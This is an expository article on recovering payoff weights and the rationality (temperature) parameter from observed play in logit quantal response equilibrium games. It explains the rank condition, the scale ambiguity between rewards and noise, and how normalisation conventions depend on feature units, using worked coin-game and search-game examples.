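# Recovering reward scale and rationality from play in quantal response equilibrium games: when the rank condition holds and when it fails

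## Noisy play and the question of what it reveals

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a model of behaviour in games where players make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones. Each player responds to what the others actually do, including their mistakes. Much of the work with the model uses known payoffs to predict how people will play. In the inverse problem, an observer sees how often each player takes each action and wants to recover the players' payoffs and how reliably they choose better actions.

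### Games and noisy responses

In a two-player game, each player chooses from a list of actions, and each pair of actions determines both players' payoffs. When the row player takes action a and the column player takes action b, the row player receives Q(a,b), an entry of the payoff matrix Q. In a zero-sum game, the column player receives −Q(a,b). A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action; μ denotes the row player's mixed strategy and ν the column player's. The expected payoff of an action is its average payoff against the opponent's mixed strategy.

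For example, in a coin game, each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins 2 if both coins show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 if they differ. If the column player shows heads with probability 0.3, heads earns the row player −0.1 on average and tails earns 0.4, so a perfect maximiser would show tails every time. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. In this game, both players show heads with probability 0.4 in equilibrium, because each player's two actions then have the same expected payoff and neither gains by switching.

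A logit response is less abrupt. It makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(expected payoff / τ), where the temperature τ measures the noise in choice. Against a column player who shows heads 30% of the time, a row player with τ = 1 shows tails with probability 0.62, and one with τ = 0.1 does so with probability 0.99. Many papers use the rationality parameter λ = 1/τ instead, and some write η for λ. A logit QRE is a pair of mixed strategies in which both players respond in this way to each other:

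μ(a) = exp(Σ_b Q(a,b)ν(b) / τ) / (the sum of the same expression over all row actions)

ν(b) = exp(−Σ_a Q(a,b)μ(a) / τ) / (the sum of the same expression over all column actions)

These are fixed-point equations in which μ and ν depend on each other. An equilibrium is a pair (μ, ν) that satisfies both equations. The coin game has the following equilibria.

| Temperature τ | Row player shows heads | Column player shows heads |
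|---|---|---|
| grows without limit | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.511 | 0.486 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 |
| falls to zero | 0.400 | 0.400 |

As the temperature falls, the row player's probability of playing heads rises above one half and then declines. At high temperature the column player plays heads and tails almost equally often, which makes heads the better choice for the row player. As the temperature drops, the column player moves towards tails, and heads loses its advantage. This feedback between the players distinguishes a QRE from a single person's noisy choice.

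Both limits hold in every zero-sum game. As τ grows, the exponents shrink to zero because the fixed payoffs are divided by τ, so play becomes uniform. As τ falls to zero, play approaches Nash equilibrium, because a player with m actions can gain at most τ log m by deviating from the QRE strategy. In the coin game at τ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.07.

### Where the model came from

Psychologists modeled choice as a noisy reaction to a stimulus before the idea was used in games. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace it to Thurstone and Luce, whose field studied how people judge which of two lights or sounds is stronger. People's answers followed the difference in intensity, with some randomness when the difference was small. Luce's simplest rule sets the probability of an option equal to its share of the total intensity. The rule works poorly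 when payoffs replace intensities, because payoffs can be negative and because adding a constant to all of them changes the probabilities. For example, payoffs of 1 and 2 give the worse option a probability of 0.33, while payoffs of 11 and 12 give it 0.48. The logit rule avoids both problems by using the exponential of the payoffs. Only the difference between payoffs then matters, so at τ = 1 the worse option has a probability of 0.27 in both cases.

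McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought this kind of choice rule into game theory. They required players' beliefs about one another to match the noisy choices those beliefs produce. They proved that such an equilibrium always exists and that the logit version approaches a subset of the Nash equilibria as the error goes to zero. They also fitted the model to data from a range of experiments.

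### Two readings of the noise

One reading treats the noise as random shocks to payoffs. Before choosing, a player adds an independent random draw to the expected payoff of each action and takes the action with the highest total. If the draws come from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with scale τ, the choice probabilities are exactly logit. The draws have a standard deviation of about 1.28τ, so τ has the same units as the payoffs. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) mentions several things a shock can represent, such as errors in working out an action's expected payoff and real influences on the player's utility that the analyst has left out of the model.

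In the other reading, the payoffs are not random. The player chooses a probability distribution p over actions to maximize the expected payoff plus a bonus of τ times the entropy of p, H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a). Entropy is zero when the player always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, log m, when all m actions are equally likely. The bonus therefore rewards spreading probability across actions, more strongly when τ is larger. Write u(a) for the expected payoff of action a. At the best distribution, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, so u(a) − τ log p(a) is the same for every action. Solving for p(a) gives a probability proportional to exp(u(a)/τ), which is again the logit response.

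Economists knew of this coincidence for the logit rule long before *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2002) showed how far it extends. For any shock distribution that meets mild smoothness conditions, some bonus function produces the same choices. But with four or more actions, some bonus functions produce choices that no shock distribution can reproduce. In the logit case, at least, an observer cannot tell from choice frequencies which reading is right. A high estimated temperature may mean that the players calculate badly, or that they care about something the observer didn't measure.

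The entropy reading has a mathematical advantage in zero-sum games. It turns the two fixed-point equations into a single optimisation problem, in which the row player maximises and the column player minimises

Σ μ(a)Q(a,b)ν(b) + τH(μ) − τH(ν).

Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, note that this game has exactly one solution, the QRE, whenever τ is above zero. In any zero-sum problem of this form, if (μ, ν) and (μ′, ν′) are both equilibria, then μ and μ′ must both be best responses to ν. But the entropy term makes the row player's objective strictly concave, which allows only one best response, so μ and μ′ must be the same. The same argument applies to the column player.

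A game can have several QREs at low temperature, for example when both players want to match each other's choice. In a zero-sum game, each combination of payoff matrix and temperature gives exactly one pattern of play. But nothing so far rules out different combinations giving the same pattern.

### The inverse problem

Researchers want to use the model to infer payoffs from play because payoffs are often hidden. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of firms whose pricing algorithms react to one another and defenders who respond to attacks on a computer network. In both cases, an outsider can observe the moves but not the objectives.

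Without further structure, the payoffs cannot be recovered from play. A game with ten actions on each side has 100 payoffs, while the two mixed strategies contain only 18 free numbers, nine for each player. The usual remedy is to assume that payoffs depend on a few features. The feature vector φ(a,b) lists the known features of an action pair, and the reward vector θ holds the unknown weight on each feature. The payoff Q(a,b) is their inner product, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. In the coin game, one feature could equal 1 when the coins match and −1 when they differ, and another could equal 1 when both show heads and 0 otherwise. The weights θ = (1, 1) then reproduce the payoffs of 2, 1 and −1.

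Liao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the temperature τ and has to estimate only θ. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) estimate θ and τ together. This problem is harder but more realistic, because an observer has no measurement of how noisy the players are. Both papers assume that the two players have the same temperature.

### Identification and rank

Whether the problem has an answer is a question of identification, not estimation. Estimation deals with a limited record, say 500 rounds of the coin game, from which the observer can work out the action probabilities only roughly. Identification concerns whether we would know the parameters if we knew the whole population behind the data, as Lewbel (2018) puts it in *The Identification Zoo*. For a QRE, this means giving the observer the exact μ and ν, as if from endless play, and asking which values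 of θ and τ could have produced them. Those values form the identified set. If it has a single member, economists call the parameters point identified.

Lewbel stresses that this question logically comes before estimation. If two values of a parameter imply the same distribution of data, no estimator can converge to the true one, however much data it has. His historical example is Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. More sales records would only have given a more precise estimate of the supply curve. Identification also depends on the model, so an answer for logit QRE with linear features may not hold under other assumptions.

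Taking logarithms of the equilibrium equations turns them into a linear system, Xθ = τy, in which the design matrix X comes from the features and the observed strategies, and the log-ratio vector y comes from the observed strategies alone. Suppose for the moment that the observer knows τ. Whether the system determines θ then depends on the columns of X, one for each feature. Consider a matrix with two columns:

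X = [ 1  2 ]
  [ 3  6 ]

If X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), the weights θ = (3, 1) and θ = (1, 2) both give Xθ = (5, 15). Because the right column is twice the left, taking 2 units of weight off the left-hand feature and adding 1 to the other leaves the product unchanged. The change (−2, 1) is a null direction, meaning that X sends it to zero, so adding it to the weights does not affect the observed play. If the 6 were a 1, the columns would not be proportional, and only θ = (3, 1) would give (5, 10).

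Columns of a matrix are independent if none is a linear combination of the others, and the column rank is the largest number of independent columns in the matrix. The matrix above has column rank 1, and the altered one has column rank 2. The rank condition requires X to have full column rank, meaning as many independent columns as θ has entries, which rules out null directions. Liao and colleagues prove that, with the temperature given, exactly one θ fits the play if this condition holds and more than one does if it fails.

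Each column gives the average difference in one feature between a player's actions, given how the opponent actually plays. If two columns are proportional, the two features affect the players' incentives in the same proportions, so an observer cannot tell from their choices which feature they care about. The averages depend on μ and ν, so the same features can pass the test in one equilibrium and fail it in another. The coin game passes at τ = 1. With tails as the reference action, its columns are roughly (−0.44, 0.05) and (0.39, −0.49), which are not proportional, so an observer who knows that τ is 1 can recover the weights (1, 1).

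An observer who does not know τ cannot recover the reward scale, even with full column rank. If one pair of players plays the coin game for dollars at a temperature of one dollar, and another pair plays it for cents at a temperature of one cent, the row player in both pairs shows heads 48.9% of the time and the column player 39.1%. The observer cannot tell the pairs apart from their play, however long the record, although the first pair plays for a hundred times as much and tolerates errors a hundred times as costly. Virk and colleagues start their analysis from the observation that a careful player with little at stake can look exactly like a careless player with much at stake.

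## From observed play to linear equations in the rewards

Computing an equilibrium from the payoffs usually takes an iterative method, because each player's strategy in the logit equations depends on the other's through an exponential. The inverse problem is easier. An observer who knows μ and ν can substitute them into the equations and take logarithms, which gives equations that are linear in the unknown rewards. Liao and colleagues assume that the observer also knows the temperature τ. Without it, the equations determine at most the ratio θ/τ.

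### Taking logarithms

Write u(a) = Σ_b Q(a,b)ν(b) for the row player's expected payoff from action a, and Z for the sum of exp(u(a′)/τ) over all the row player's actions a′. The logit response is then μ(a) = exp(u(a)/τ)/Z. The normalising sum Z is awkward because it contains every entry of the payoff matrix, but it is the same for all of the row player's actions. Dividing the probability of action a by that of a reference action, say action 1, therefore removes it:

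μ(a)/μ(1) = [exp(u(a)/τ)/Z] / [exp(u(1)/τ)/Z] = exp((u(a) − u(1))/τ)

Taking natural logarithms and multiplying by τ gives

u(a) − u(1) = τ log(μ(a)/μ(1)).

The left side is the payoff advantage of action a over the reference action, and the observer knows everything on the right side. If a player chooses an action twice as often as the reference action, it is worth 0.69τ more, and if ten times as often, 2.30τ more. The logarithms are always defined because a logit response gives every action a positive probability.

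The same steps work for the column player, whose expected payoff from action b is −Σ_a Q(a,b)μ(a). The minus sign reverses the order of the subtraction:

Σ_a μ(a)[Q(a,1) − Q(a,b)] = τ log(ν(b)/ν(1))

The row player has m actions, and each one other than the reference gives an equation, for a total of m − 1. The column player's n actions likewise give n − 1, so an m by n game has m + n − 2 equations. A payoff matrix satisfies these logarithmic equations exactly when it satisfies the original logit equations, because the ratios μ(a)/μ(1) determine μ, since its probabilities sum to one, and the same holds for ν.

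The choice of reference action does not change the solutions. Subtracting the equation for action 2 from the equation for action 3 gives the equation for action 3 with action 2 as the reference, so changing the reference only recombines the equations.

### Building X and y

If each payoff Q(a,b) is the inner product of φ(a,b) and θ, these equations become the system Xθ = τy. Each equation gives one row of the design matrix X and one entry of the log-ratio vector y.

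| Equation | Row of X | Entry of y |
|---|---|---|
| Row player, action a (a = 2, …, m) | Σ_b ν(b)[φ(a,b) − φ(1,b)] | log(μ(a)/μ(1)) |
| Column player, action b (b = 2, …, n) | Σ_a μ(a)[φ(a,1) − φ(a,b)] | log(ν(b)/ν(1)) |

To build a row of X for the row player, the observer averages the features of action a over the column player's actual play, does the same for the reference action, and subtracts. The row has d entries, one per feature. Neither X nor y involves θ, so the observer can compute both, and check the rank of X, before trying to recover any rewards.

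Virk and colleagues use these signs. Liao and colleagues multiply the column player's equations by −1, which changes neither the solutions nor the rank.

### A search game

A searcher and a hider each choose one of two places. If both choose place 1, the searcher gains θ1 and the hider loses the same amount. If both choose place 2, the amount is θ2, and if they choose different places neither gains anything. With the searcher as the row player, the payoff matrix is

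Q = [ θ1  0 ]
    [ 0  θ2 ]

The features are φ(1,1) = (1, 0), φ(2,2) = (0, 1), and φ(1,2) = φ(2,1) = (0, 0). Suppose the searcher goes to each place half the time, so μ = (1/2, 1/2), and the hider chooses place 1 a third of the time, so ν = (1/3, 2/3).

The searcher's equation compares place 2 with place 1. Given the hider's behaviour, the average features of place 2 are (0, 2/3) and those of place 1 are (1/3, 0). The difference, (−1/3, 2/3), is the top row of X. The searcher chooses the two places equally often, so the top entry of y is log 1 = 0.

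For the hider, the average features of place 1 minus those of place 2 are (1/2, 0) − (0, 1/2) = (1/2, −1/2). The hider chooses place 2 twice as often as place 1, so the entry of y is log 2. The complete system is

X = [ −1/3   2/3 ]        y = [ 0 ]
    [  1/2  −1/2 ]            [ log 2 ]

The top equation reads −θ1/3 + 2θ2/3 = 0, so θ1 = 2θ2. Putting this into the other equation, θ1/2 − θ2/2 = τ log 2, gives θ2 = 2τ log 2. The answer is

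θ/τ = (4 log 2, 2 log 2), or about (2.77, 1.39).

Recomputing the logit responses confirms it. In units of τ, the searcher expects 4 log 2 × 1/3 from place 1 and 2 log 2 × 2/3 from place 2. Both equal (4/3) log 2, so a logit searcher chooses each place half the time. The hider expects −4 log 2 × 1/2 = −2 log 2 from place 1 and −2 log 2 × 1/2 = −log 2 from place 2. The exponentials of these are 1/4 and 1/2. Dividing each by their sum, 3/4, shows that a logit hider chooses place 1 with probability 1/3 and place 2 with probability 2/3.

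The searcher splits evenly between the two places because a find in place 1 is worth twice as much but the hider is there half as often, which leaves the searcher indifferent. The searcher's behaviour determines this two-to-one ratio but not the size of the rewards relative to the temperature. The size comes from the hider, who avoids place 1 strongly enough to be in place 2 twice as often.

### When only one reward vector fits

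These equations give a short proof of the theorem by Liao and colleagues that, at a known temperature, exactly one θ fits the play if and only if X has rank d. The linear equations are equivalent to the logit equations, so θ produces the observed play exactly when Xθ = τy. The true vector θ* solves this system, and it is the only solution exactly when X has rank d.

Suppose first that X has rank d, and let θ′ be any solution. Subtracting Xθ* = τy from Xθ′ = τy gives X(θ′ − θ*) = 0. Because X has full column rank, only the zero vector solves Xv = 0, so θ′ = θ*.

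If the rank of X is below d, there is a nonzero vector ξ with Xξ = 0. Then X(θ* + cξ) = Xθ* = τy for every real number c, so the solutions include the entire line θ* + cξ, and every point on it produces exactly the same play as θ*.

When X has rank d, the solution is θ = τ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where Xᵀ is the transpose of X. If X is square, as in the search game, this simplifies to θ = τX⁻¹y.

The theorem assumes that some θ* produced the play through the given features and the logit rule. In some games the observer can test this assumption. In one simulated example, Liao and colleagues give the players four and six actions and use two features, so there are eight equations for two unknowns. Two independent equations are enough to find θ, which must also satisfy the other six. If exact strategies fail this check, no reward vector explains them, and the features or the model of behaviour must be wrong.

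The search game allows no such test, because it has two equations and two unknowns. Whenever X has rank 2, some pair of weights fits the play perfectly. For example, if the searcher chose place 1 with probability 0.9 and the hider chose it with probability 0.8, the equations would give weights of about −5.0 and −30.9 in units of τ. With these weights, the searcher is penalized for finding the hider, especially in place 2. The searcher may really have such rewards, or the players may not be playing a quantal response equilibrium, and the equations give no way to tell which.

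### Why counting equations is not enough

X has m + n − 2 rows and its rank cannot exceed that number, so the rank condition can hold only if d is at most m + n − 2. For the same reason, an observer cannot recover an unrestricted payoff matrix, as Ling, Fang and Kolter noted in *What Game Are We Playing?* (2018).

With unrestricted payoffs, none of the m + n − 2 equations is redundant, so the shortfall is exactly mn − (m + n − 2), which is the dimension of the set of matrices that fit the play. For a game with ten actions on each side, this is 100 − 18 = 82. In any combination of the row player's equations, the coefficient of Q(a,b) is c(a)ν(b) for some numbers c(a). In any combination of the column player's equations, it is μ(a)e(b), where the numbers e(b) add up to zero. If these coefficients were equal for every pair of actions, summing over b would give c(a) = 0 for every a, so neither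 player's equations can be derived from the other's.

In the search game the dimension is 4 − 2 = 2. One of the two free directions adds the same constant to all four payoffs, which never affects choices. The other is less obvious:

F = [  2  −1 ]
    [ −2   1 ]

Both rows of F average to zero under the hider's probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and both columns average to zero under the searcher's even split. Adding any multiple of F to the payoffs therefore changes neither player's incentives, so their play stays the same. The earlier calculation found a unique answer only because the features forced the payoff to be zero whenever the players chose different places. The observer has to know in advance that these payoffs are zero, because they cannot confirm it from the play.

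The same matrix shows why d ≤ m + n − 2 does not guarantee a unique answer. Suppose the observer used F as one feature and "both choose place 1" as the other. There would still be two equations and two unknowns, but the column of X for F would contain only zeros, so the rank would be 1 and the weight on F could take any value. Liao and colleagues simulate a larger game with six actions per player and six features. It has ten equations for six unknowns, yet more than one reward vector fits.

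A feature with the same value for all action pairs violates the rank condition in every game because it produces a column of zeros. Including two copies of one feature also violates it, because their columns are identical. But a feature that one player cannot influence may still be useful in a zero-sum game. Suppose the row player's payoff contains a bonus that depends only on the column player's action. The bonus gives the row player no reason to prefer one action to another, so it contributes zeros to the row player's equations. However, it reduces the column player's payoff, which gives the column player a reason to avoid the actions that trigger it, so its weight appears in the column player's equations.

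### Why the rank depends on how people play

An observer can rule out constant and duplicate features by inspecting the feature list, but cannot confirm from the list alone that X has full rank, because each row of X is an average over an opponent's equilibrium strategy.

For general play, the design matrix of the search game is

X = [ −ν1   1 − ν1 ]
    [  μ1   −(1 − μ1) ]

where μ1 and ν1 are the probabilities with which the searcher and the hider choose place 1. Its determinant is

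ν1(1 − μ1) − (1 − ν1)μ1 = ν1 − μ1.

A square matrix has full rank exactly when its determinant is not zero, so the rank condition fails exactly when both players choose place 1 with the same probability. In the worked example, the determinant is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, so there is a single answer.

The equilibrium conditions restrict this further. Suppose both players choose place 1 with probability p. The searcher's log-ratio is then ((1 − p)θ2 − pθ1)/τ, and the hider's is the negative of this because their interests are opposed. Since the players use the same probabilities, their log-ratios must also be equal. Both are therefore zero, so p = 1/2 and θ1 = θ2. Conversely, if θ1 = θ2, both players choose each place with probability 1/2 in equilibrium. The following equilibria all use the same two features, with τ = 1.

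| θ1 | θ2 | Searcher chooses place 1 | Hider chooses place 1 | Determinant of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.588 | 0.357 | −0.231 |
| 2.77 | 1.39 | 0.500 | 0.333 | −0.167 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 0.499 | 0.476 | −0.024 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

With equal weights, both equations reduce to θ1 = θ2, so the observer cannot determine their common value. Whether the rewards are identifiable therefore depends on the rewards themselves, through the play they produce. A researcher who designs the features before seeing data cannot be sure they will be enough to identify the rewards.

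The same averaging makes it harder for economists to infer firms' profits from their decisions to enter markets. Liu and Lin (2026) point out in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* that a payoff that depends on a rival's action can look identical to one that does not, if the two have the same average over the rival's behaviour. Suppose a firm gains 3 from entering a market when its rival stays out and loses 1 when the rival enters too. If the rival enters half the time, the firm gains 1 on average, the same as a firm that earns 1 from entering whatever its rival does. Economists then cannot tell the two firms apart from their entry decisions, even with a feature list that distinguishes their payoffs. If the rival enters three-quarters of the time, the first firm's average gain falls to 0 while the second's stays at 1.

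### The same problem under Nash equilibrium

These equations depend on the players making mistakes. In a Nash equilibrium, a player uses only actions with the highest expected payoff, so all the actions in use are equally good. The probabilities of a player's own actions therefore don't measure how much better one is than another. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, write the Nash conditions as an equality for each action a player uses and an inequality for each action the player avoids.

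In a Nash equilibrium where both players use all their actions, every payoff difference is zero and the system Xθ = τy becomes Xθ = 0. In the search game with θ = (2, 1), both players choose place 1 with probability 1/3 at the Nash equilibrium, and both equations reduce to θ1 = 2θ2. The vectors (2, 1) and (200, 100) both satisfy this equation, as does (−2, −1), which describes a searcher who would rather not find the hider. The vector (0, 0) is also a solution, and Barbara and colleagues note that the zero payoff matrix is compatible with any equilibrium. More generally, if Xθ = 0 has a nonzero solution, the columns of X are dependent, so under Nash play of this kind the rank condition can hold only when the rewards are all zero.

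Players who leave some actions unused reveal even less. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider two hunters who each choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. The observer sees both hunt the stag. If this is a Nash equilibrium, each hunter must do at least as well from the stag as from the hare when the other hunts the stag. This gives one inequality per hunter and doesn't constrain the payoffs when the other hunts the hare. Some of the payoff tables that fit make hunting the stag the best choice whatever the other does. Others create new equilibria in which one hunter hunts the stag and the other the hare. These games give different predictions about what would happen if one hunter changed behaviour.

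Ling and colleagues add a practical objection to using Nash equilibrium for this purpose. A small change in the payoffs can make equilibrium strategies jump, which rules out learning methods that adjust payoffs gradually to match observed play.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) show in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* that noisy choices supply much of the missing information in games where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. In their example, one action always gives the follower a payoff of 1 and the other always gives 0.9. A perfectly rational follower never takes the worse action, and would behave the same way if that action's payoff were 0.1, so an observer learns only which action is better. A logit follower sometimes takes the worse action, with a probability of about 0.32 at λ = 7.6, a value Wu and colleagues cite from experiments with people. An observer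 who knows λ can divide the log-ratio of the two probabilities, log(0.32/0.68) ≈ −0.76, by 7.6 to recover the payoff difference of −0.1.

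## Separating reward scale from temperature

The equations for the search game gave rewards of 2.77 and 1.39 in units of the temperature, but they did not give the temperature. Suppose θ and τ fit the observed play, so that Xθ = τy, and multiply both by the same positive number k. Then

X(kθ) = k(Xθ) = k(τy) = (kτ)y,

so kθ and kτ fit the same X and y. This is the scale ambiguity, and it is why an observer could not tell the pair playing the coin game for dollars from the pair playing for cents.

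### What full rank identifies

Dividing the system by τ gives Xβ = y, where β = θ/τ. If X has full column rank, this system has only one solution, so the observer can recover the ratio β exactly. The pairs (θ, τ) that fit the play are then exactly those of the form (tβ, t) with t > 0, so the identified set is a ray from the origin. In the search game, it consists of all points (θ1, θ2, τ) = (2.77t, 1.39t, t).

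Giving the players more actions does not reduce the ray of solutions to a single point. If the observer treats τ as one more unknown, the system becomes Xθ − τy = 0, with d + 1 unknowns. The true values of θ and τ solve it, and so do all their positive multiples. If one player has four actions, the other has six, and there are two features, the system has eight equations in three unknowns, but every point on the ray still solves it.

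Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, gives a general test for what an observer can learn in such cases. He sorts a model's unknowns into classes whose members are indistinguishable under the model, and proves that data cannot identify a quantity that varies within a class. Each ray is one of these classes. In the search game, the ratio θ1/θ2 passes the test because it equals 2 at every point on the ray, while the reward θ1 fails because it takes every positive value there.

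### Adding a known length

To pick out one point on the ray, the observer needs a normalisation constraint. Virk and colleagues assume that the observer knows the length of the reward vector, ‖θ‖ = √(θ1² + … + θd²), and that it equals some number C above zero. Their Theorem 4.4 states that θ and τ are then uniquely identifiable if and only if two conditions hold:

- X has full column rank.
- Play is not uniform, so y is not the zero vector.

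To see that the conditions are sufficient, recall that with full rank any pair that fits must satisfy θ = τβ. Because y is not zero, β cannot be zero either. Taking lengths on both sides of θ = τβ gives C = τ‖β‖, and so

τ = C/‖β‖ and θ = Cβ/‖β‖.

The observer knows every quantity on both right-hand sides, which completes the proof. In the search game, ‖β‖ is about 3.10, so an observer who knows that the reward vector has length 1 can conclude that τ is 0.323 and θ is (0.894, 0.447).

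The last step also relies on τ being positive, which the model assumes. The pair (−θ, −τ) has the same length and solves the same equations, but it describes players with the opposite rewards who choose worse actions more often than better ones.

The rank condition is necessary because, without it, the observer can add a null direction to θ, rescale to length C and get another pair that fits. The condition on uniform play is redundant. If play is uniform, y is zero and the system reduces to Xθ = 0. Full column rank then forces θ to be zero, which contradicts its positive length. Virk and colleagues call this case infeasible in their Appendix D.1. So if play is uniform and the rewards are not all zero, the rank condition has failed, as it did in the search game when both places were worth the same.

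Without the length assumption, uniform play and full rank can occur together. Suppose the row player receives θ1 for choosing action 1, whatever the column player does, plus θ2 whenever the column player chooses action 1. X then has rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1), so it has full rank in every equilibrium. If both players choose their two actions equally often, the observer can conclude that θ1 and θ2 are both zero. The temperature remains unknown, because players whose rewards are all zero behave the same way at every temperature.

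### Choosing a point on the ray

An observer will seldom know the length of a weight vector before knowing the weights. Virk and colleagues set C to 1 "without loss of generality", and this is harmless if the observer knows C, because dividing all payoffs and the temperature by C only changes the unit of measurement. An observer who does not know C can still set it to 1, but then the choice is a convention. It selects one point on the ray and gives no information about where the true point lies. Other conventions select other points:

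| Convention | τ | θ1 | θ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward vector has length 1 | 0.323 | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| Largest payoff is 1 | 0.361 | 1 | 0.5 |
| θ2 is 1 | 0.721 | 2 | 1 |
| τ is 1 | 1 | 2.77 | 1.39 |

All four rows produce the same play. The highest temperature in the table is about three times the lowest, but the players are equally rational in every row.

Under Gao's definition, a normalisation must select exactly one member of every class. Setting τ to 1 always does so. Setting the length to 1 works unless all the rewards are zero. Setting θ2 to 1 works only if θ2 is positive, which the observer may not know in advance. In the earlier example, the equations gave θ2 = −30.9τ, so no positive temperature would make θ2 equal to 1.

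Fixing a single weight also distorts the estimates when that weight is close to zero. Suppose the observed play gives β = (2.77, 0.01). Setting θ2 to 1 makes τ equal to 100 and θ1 equal to 277. If β is (2.77, 0.02) instead, τ falls to 50 and θ1 to 139, although play is almost the same. If the length of θ is set to 1 instead, τ is about 0.361 and θ1 about 1 in both cases. Gao shows that this distortion can make two sequences of estimates appear to move apart when their directions are converging, and he recommends caution with standard errors calculated in such units.

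A convention based on the largest payoff has a different weakness, because adding the same constant to every payoff changes the largest payoff but not the players' behaviour. The search game avoids this problem because its features fix the payoff at zero when the searcher misses. Without such a zero, an observer can instead fix the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. In the search game, setting this gap to 1 also gives a τ of 0.361.

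### The length depends on the features

The length of θ depends on the units of the features as well as on the payoffs. Suppose feature 1 counts the boxes that the searcher finds in place 1, and each box holds ten items. If the observer counts items instead, the feature becomes ten times as large, so its weight must be a tenth as large to describe the same payoffs. The ratio β changes from (2.77, 1.39) to (0.277, 1.39), and its length falls from 3.10 to 1.41. Setting the length of θ to 1 then gives a temperature of about 0.707 instead of 0.323.

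The inferred payoffs change by the same factor. A find in place 1 is worth 0.894 when feature 1 counts boxes and 10 × 0.196, or 1.96, when it counts items. By choosing the unit for feature 1, the observer could obtain any temperature between 0 and 0.721 from the same play. The other three conventions in the table give the same temperature whether feature 1 counts boxes or items, although changing the units of feature 2 would affect the convention for θ2.

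Describing the payoffs with different features has a similar effect even if the units stay the same. The observer could replace the two features with "the searcher finds the hider" and "the searcher finds the hider in place 1". With weights of θ2 and θ1 − θ2 respectively, these features produce the same payoff matrices as before. Both weights equal 1.39τ in this game, so setting the length of the weight vector to 1 gives a temperature of 0.510.

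If the observer actually knows the length of the rewards, changing units does not change the temperature, as long as the length is converted too. Rewards of (0.894, 0.447) per box become (0.0894, 0.447) after the switch to items, and their length becomes 0.456. Using 0.456 for C gives a temperature of 0.323 again. So saying that the rewards have length 1 is meaningful only for a particular list of features in particular units.

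Researchers who study consumer choices regard such changes of units as trivial. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, gives the example of a model of travel choices with time recorded in hours instead of minutes. The coefficient on time becomes 60 times as large and the fit stays the same, and Hess remarks that nobody would call this a different model. But if the analyst had fixed the length of the coefficient vector at 1, the change would alter the estimated temperature.

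Analysts also change units for numerical reasons. Large feature values can make the exponentials in a logit model fail on a computer, so analysts commonly rescale all features to a small range (Erickson, 2020). This changes the estimated coefficients but not the predictions. Erickson's *Identification of inferential parameters in the covariate-normalized linear conditional logit model* derives formulas for converting the coefficients back in two common cases. Someone who recovers rewards from a game with rescaled features has to convert the coefficients back before applying a known length.

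### What happens when the assumed length is wrong

Virk and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong length for the reward vector in simulated games with 20 actions per player and eight features. The true reward vector had length 5, and the true temperature was 2. They ran their method with assumed lengths from a tenth to ten times the true value. The direction of the estimated reward vector stayed accurate throughout, and the estimated temperature rose in proportion to the assumed length.

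The formulas above predict both results. Since β has length 5/2 = 2.5, assuming that θ has length 0.5 gives a temperature of about 0.2, and assuming length 50 gives about 20. θ has the same direction as β, which the method estimates before it uses the assumed length, so a bad assumption can't make the direction worse. The simulation therefore confirms that the method works as designed, but it doesn't show that we can use the method to distinguish a good assumption from a bad one.

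Their comparison with methods that assume a known temperature needs similar caution. They tested the existing method of Liao and colleagues in games with ten actions for each player, five features, a true reward vector of length 1 and a true temperature of 2. With 10,000 observed rounds, the distance between the estimated and true reward vectors was 0.50 when the method was given a temperature of 1, and 1.04 when it was given 4. Almost all of this is error in scale. Assuming half the true temperature halves every estimated reward, which moves a vector of length 1 by 0.5, and assuming twice the true temperature doubles them, which moves it by 1.

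Virk and colleagues' own method had an average error of 0.12 in this test, but they gave it the correct length of θ. If they had used a length of 0.5 or 2, its errors would also have been about 0.5 and 1, respectively. Both methods need one correct number from outside the game. An observer who knows the length of θ doesn't need to know the temperature, which is useful when they have better information about the rewards than about the noise.

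### Fixing the noise instead

Econometricians usually resolve the same ambiguity by fixing the size of the noise. If the noise consists of random shocks to payoffs, as in one of the two readings of the logit rule, setting τ to 1 fixes the variance of the shocks at π²/6, or about 1.64. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure* describes this as the standard choice for logit models. Setting the variance to 1 instead would give a temperature of 0.780 and, in the search game, rewards of (2.16, 1.08), which are smaller than those for τ = 1 by a factor of 1.28. A logit coefficient is therefore a ratio of reward to noise, even when a published table lists it as a preference.

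The same step appears in econometric models of games. Kashaev and Salcedo (2019), in *Discerning Solution Concepts*, study firms that decide whether to enter a market. They assume that the shock to each firm's profit is normally distributed with variance 1, which they call "a scale normalization". Their firms observe each other's shocks, so the model is not a QRE, but multiplying all profits and shocks by the same positive number would still leave each firm's decision unchanged.

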